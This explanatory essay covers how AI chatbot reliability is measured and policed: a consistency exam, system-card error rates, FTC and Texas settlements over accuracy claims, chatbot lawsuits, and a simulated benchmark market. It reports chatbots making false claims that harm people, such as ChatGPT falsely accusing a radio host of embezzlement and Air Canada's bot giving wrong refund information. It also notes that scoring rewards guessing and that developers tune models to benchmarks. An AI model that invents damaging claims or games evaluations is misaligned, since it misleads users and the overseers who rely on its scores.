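A model may know how to do something and still fail now and then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests for this with 544 simple prompts, some with pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four similar questions, and the strictest score counts a family only if the model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and variations.

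The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right but averaged 85.8 percent on the strict measure. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The strict score is still useful to a company that wants software to do the same job every day without supervision.

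Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly for "shock value", the surprise of seeing a leading model fail, so the results don't show how often chatbots fail at ordinary tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. An office that uses AI only for text should therefore see fewer of these mistakes.

Developers can also measure errors in real use. For the GPT-5 system card in August 2025, OpenAI checked answers to prompts from ChatGPT traffic. It reported that GPT-5's reasoning version made 65 percent fewer false claims than its predecessor, o3, and gave 78 percent fewer answers with at least one major error. Such figures reflect what people ask, but outsiders can't rerun the test because the conversations are private. OpenAI later ran a test on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, but users flag only the errors they notice, and few voters would notice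 an invented conviction for Dana Reyes.

Outsiders have begun to fill the gap by testing chatbots for unreliability. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has launched its own chatbot benchmark, whose first report is titled *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

### Cases over accuracy claims

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton's office said the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed either to explain how it calculates any such figure in its marketing or to have an independent auditor support it.

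A claim like that is very hard to prove. A company that checked summaries at random and found no severe errors would need to have checked about 300,000 to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. It would also have to define "severe".

The FTC brought similar cases under both presidents:

- DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed in September 2024 to pay $193,000. The FTC said the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer.
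- IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, settled in December 2024 over its claim that the software was free of gender and racial bias.
- Workado, which claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate, settled in April 2025. The FTC said independent testing had put the figure at 53 percent for general text.

The IntelliVision case supports the legal argument from 2022. The FTC could treat a statement about demographic bias as an unsupported product claim, so it didn't have to prove that the software had discriminated against anyone.

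All of these cases punish companies for what they said about their products. A company can comply by deleting the claim from its website without changing the software. A developer that publishes no error rate faces even less risk, so strict enforcement against inaccurate numbers could discourage companies from publishing any. The Texas settlement partly avoids this problem by specifying how to support a number.

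### Customers, competitors and regulators

The enforcement cases came too late to explain why developers started testing for factual error, and they involved small companies that sell particular products. Researchers had published TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in 2021. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on in-house tests of factual accuracy. The FTC did not open an investigation of OpenAI until that July, when it asked how the company dealt with false statements about people. The inquiry may have encouraged further work.

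Private lawsuits have put limited pressure on developers. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The following year, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a lawsuit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warns users that the chatbot makes mistakes. If warnings protect developers, but businesses that use their chatbots have to pay for errors, legal risk will influence developers mostly through these business customers.

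The evidence for customer demand is indirect but more consistent. Jackson and colleagues drew their questions from fields that account for 44 percent of US wages, and present the results as a guide to choosing a model for a particular job. Harvey helped write the rule against hallucinations in legal work, and its clients have an obvious reason to want such a rule. The developer who told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often depend on product adoption described the same motive. False answers, unlike political slant, also annoy customers of every political view.

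Developers have many short-answer tests but fewer good measures of errors in long documents, although customers need both. This is partly because short answers are easier to grade. A machine can reliably check a date or a name, whereas a biography may contain fifty claims, some of them partly true.

But customers don't always reward caution. A buyer who compares models on accuracy will prefer one that guesses, at least until the guesses cause trouble. This helps explain why scoring that rewards guessing lasted so long even though customers complain about hallucinations.

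Self-promotion doesn't explain Google's exam well, although companies also use tests for that purpose. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the exam's launch on 24 November 2026, along with a public hackathon on reliability testing. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took the first two places and Google's best came third. The winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent on the strict measure. Google may still gain a reputation for candour, or a test on which its next model can show improvement.

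### A simulated market for AI tests

In October 2026, Dave and colleagues used a computer simulation to change one cause while holding the rest constant, which researchers can't do in real markets. The simulation has six developers, a benchmark maker, a regulator, four kinds of funder, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. Each run covers 40 rounds, each representing a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. In some runs, language models make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator, while in others those actors follow fixed rules. The customers and the news outlet always follow fixed rules.

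The main measure is the gap between a model's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble what the benchmark tests. A large gap means the score overstates how well the model serves those customers. The researchers tested whether benchmark makers could shrink this gap by keeping their questions private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. In the runs that used language models, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

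The gap can widen because private questions may test a slightly different mix of skills. Suppose a model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge. On a medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65 percent and reasoning at 35 percent, it scores 60.5. If the private questions weight the two equally, its score rises to 65, though the model is no more useful to a doctor. In the simulation, developers put more effort into reasoning than knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded reasoning more. These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about what customers need and what each benchmark measures.

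News coverage affects the simulated developers mainly through their customers, more of whom look for alternatives after bad publicity. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five rounds later.

Dave and colleagues propose a direct test of media influence but did not run it. They would change how the news outlet in their model divides its attention between incidents and benchmark rankings, which could show whether coverage affects how much developers spend on safety. To test whether coverage also affects which faults developers fix, they would have to extend the model, because it has no separate category for hallucinations among its broad incident types, which include bias and misinformation, and gives developers only one safety budget for every kind of harm.
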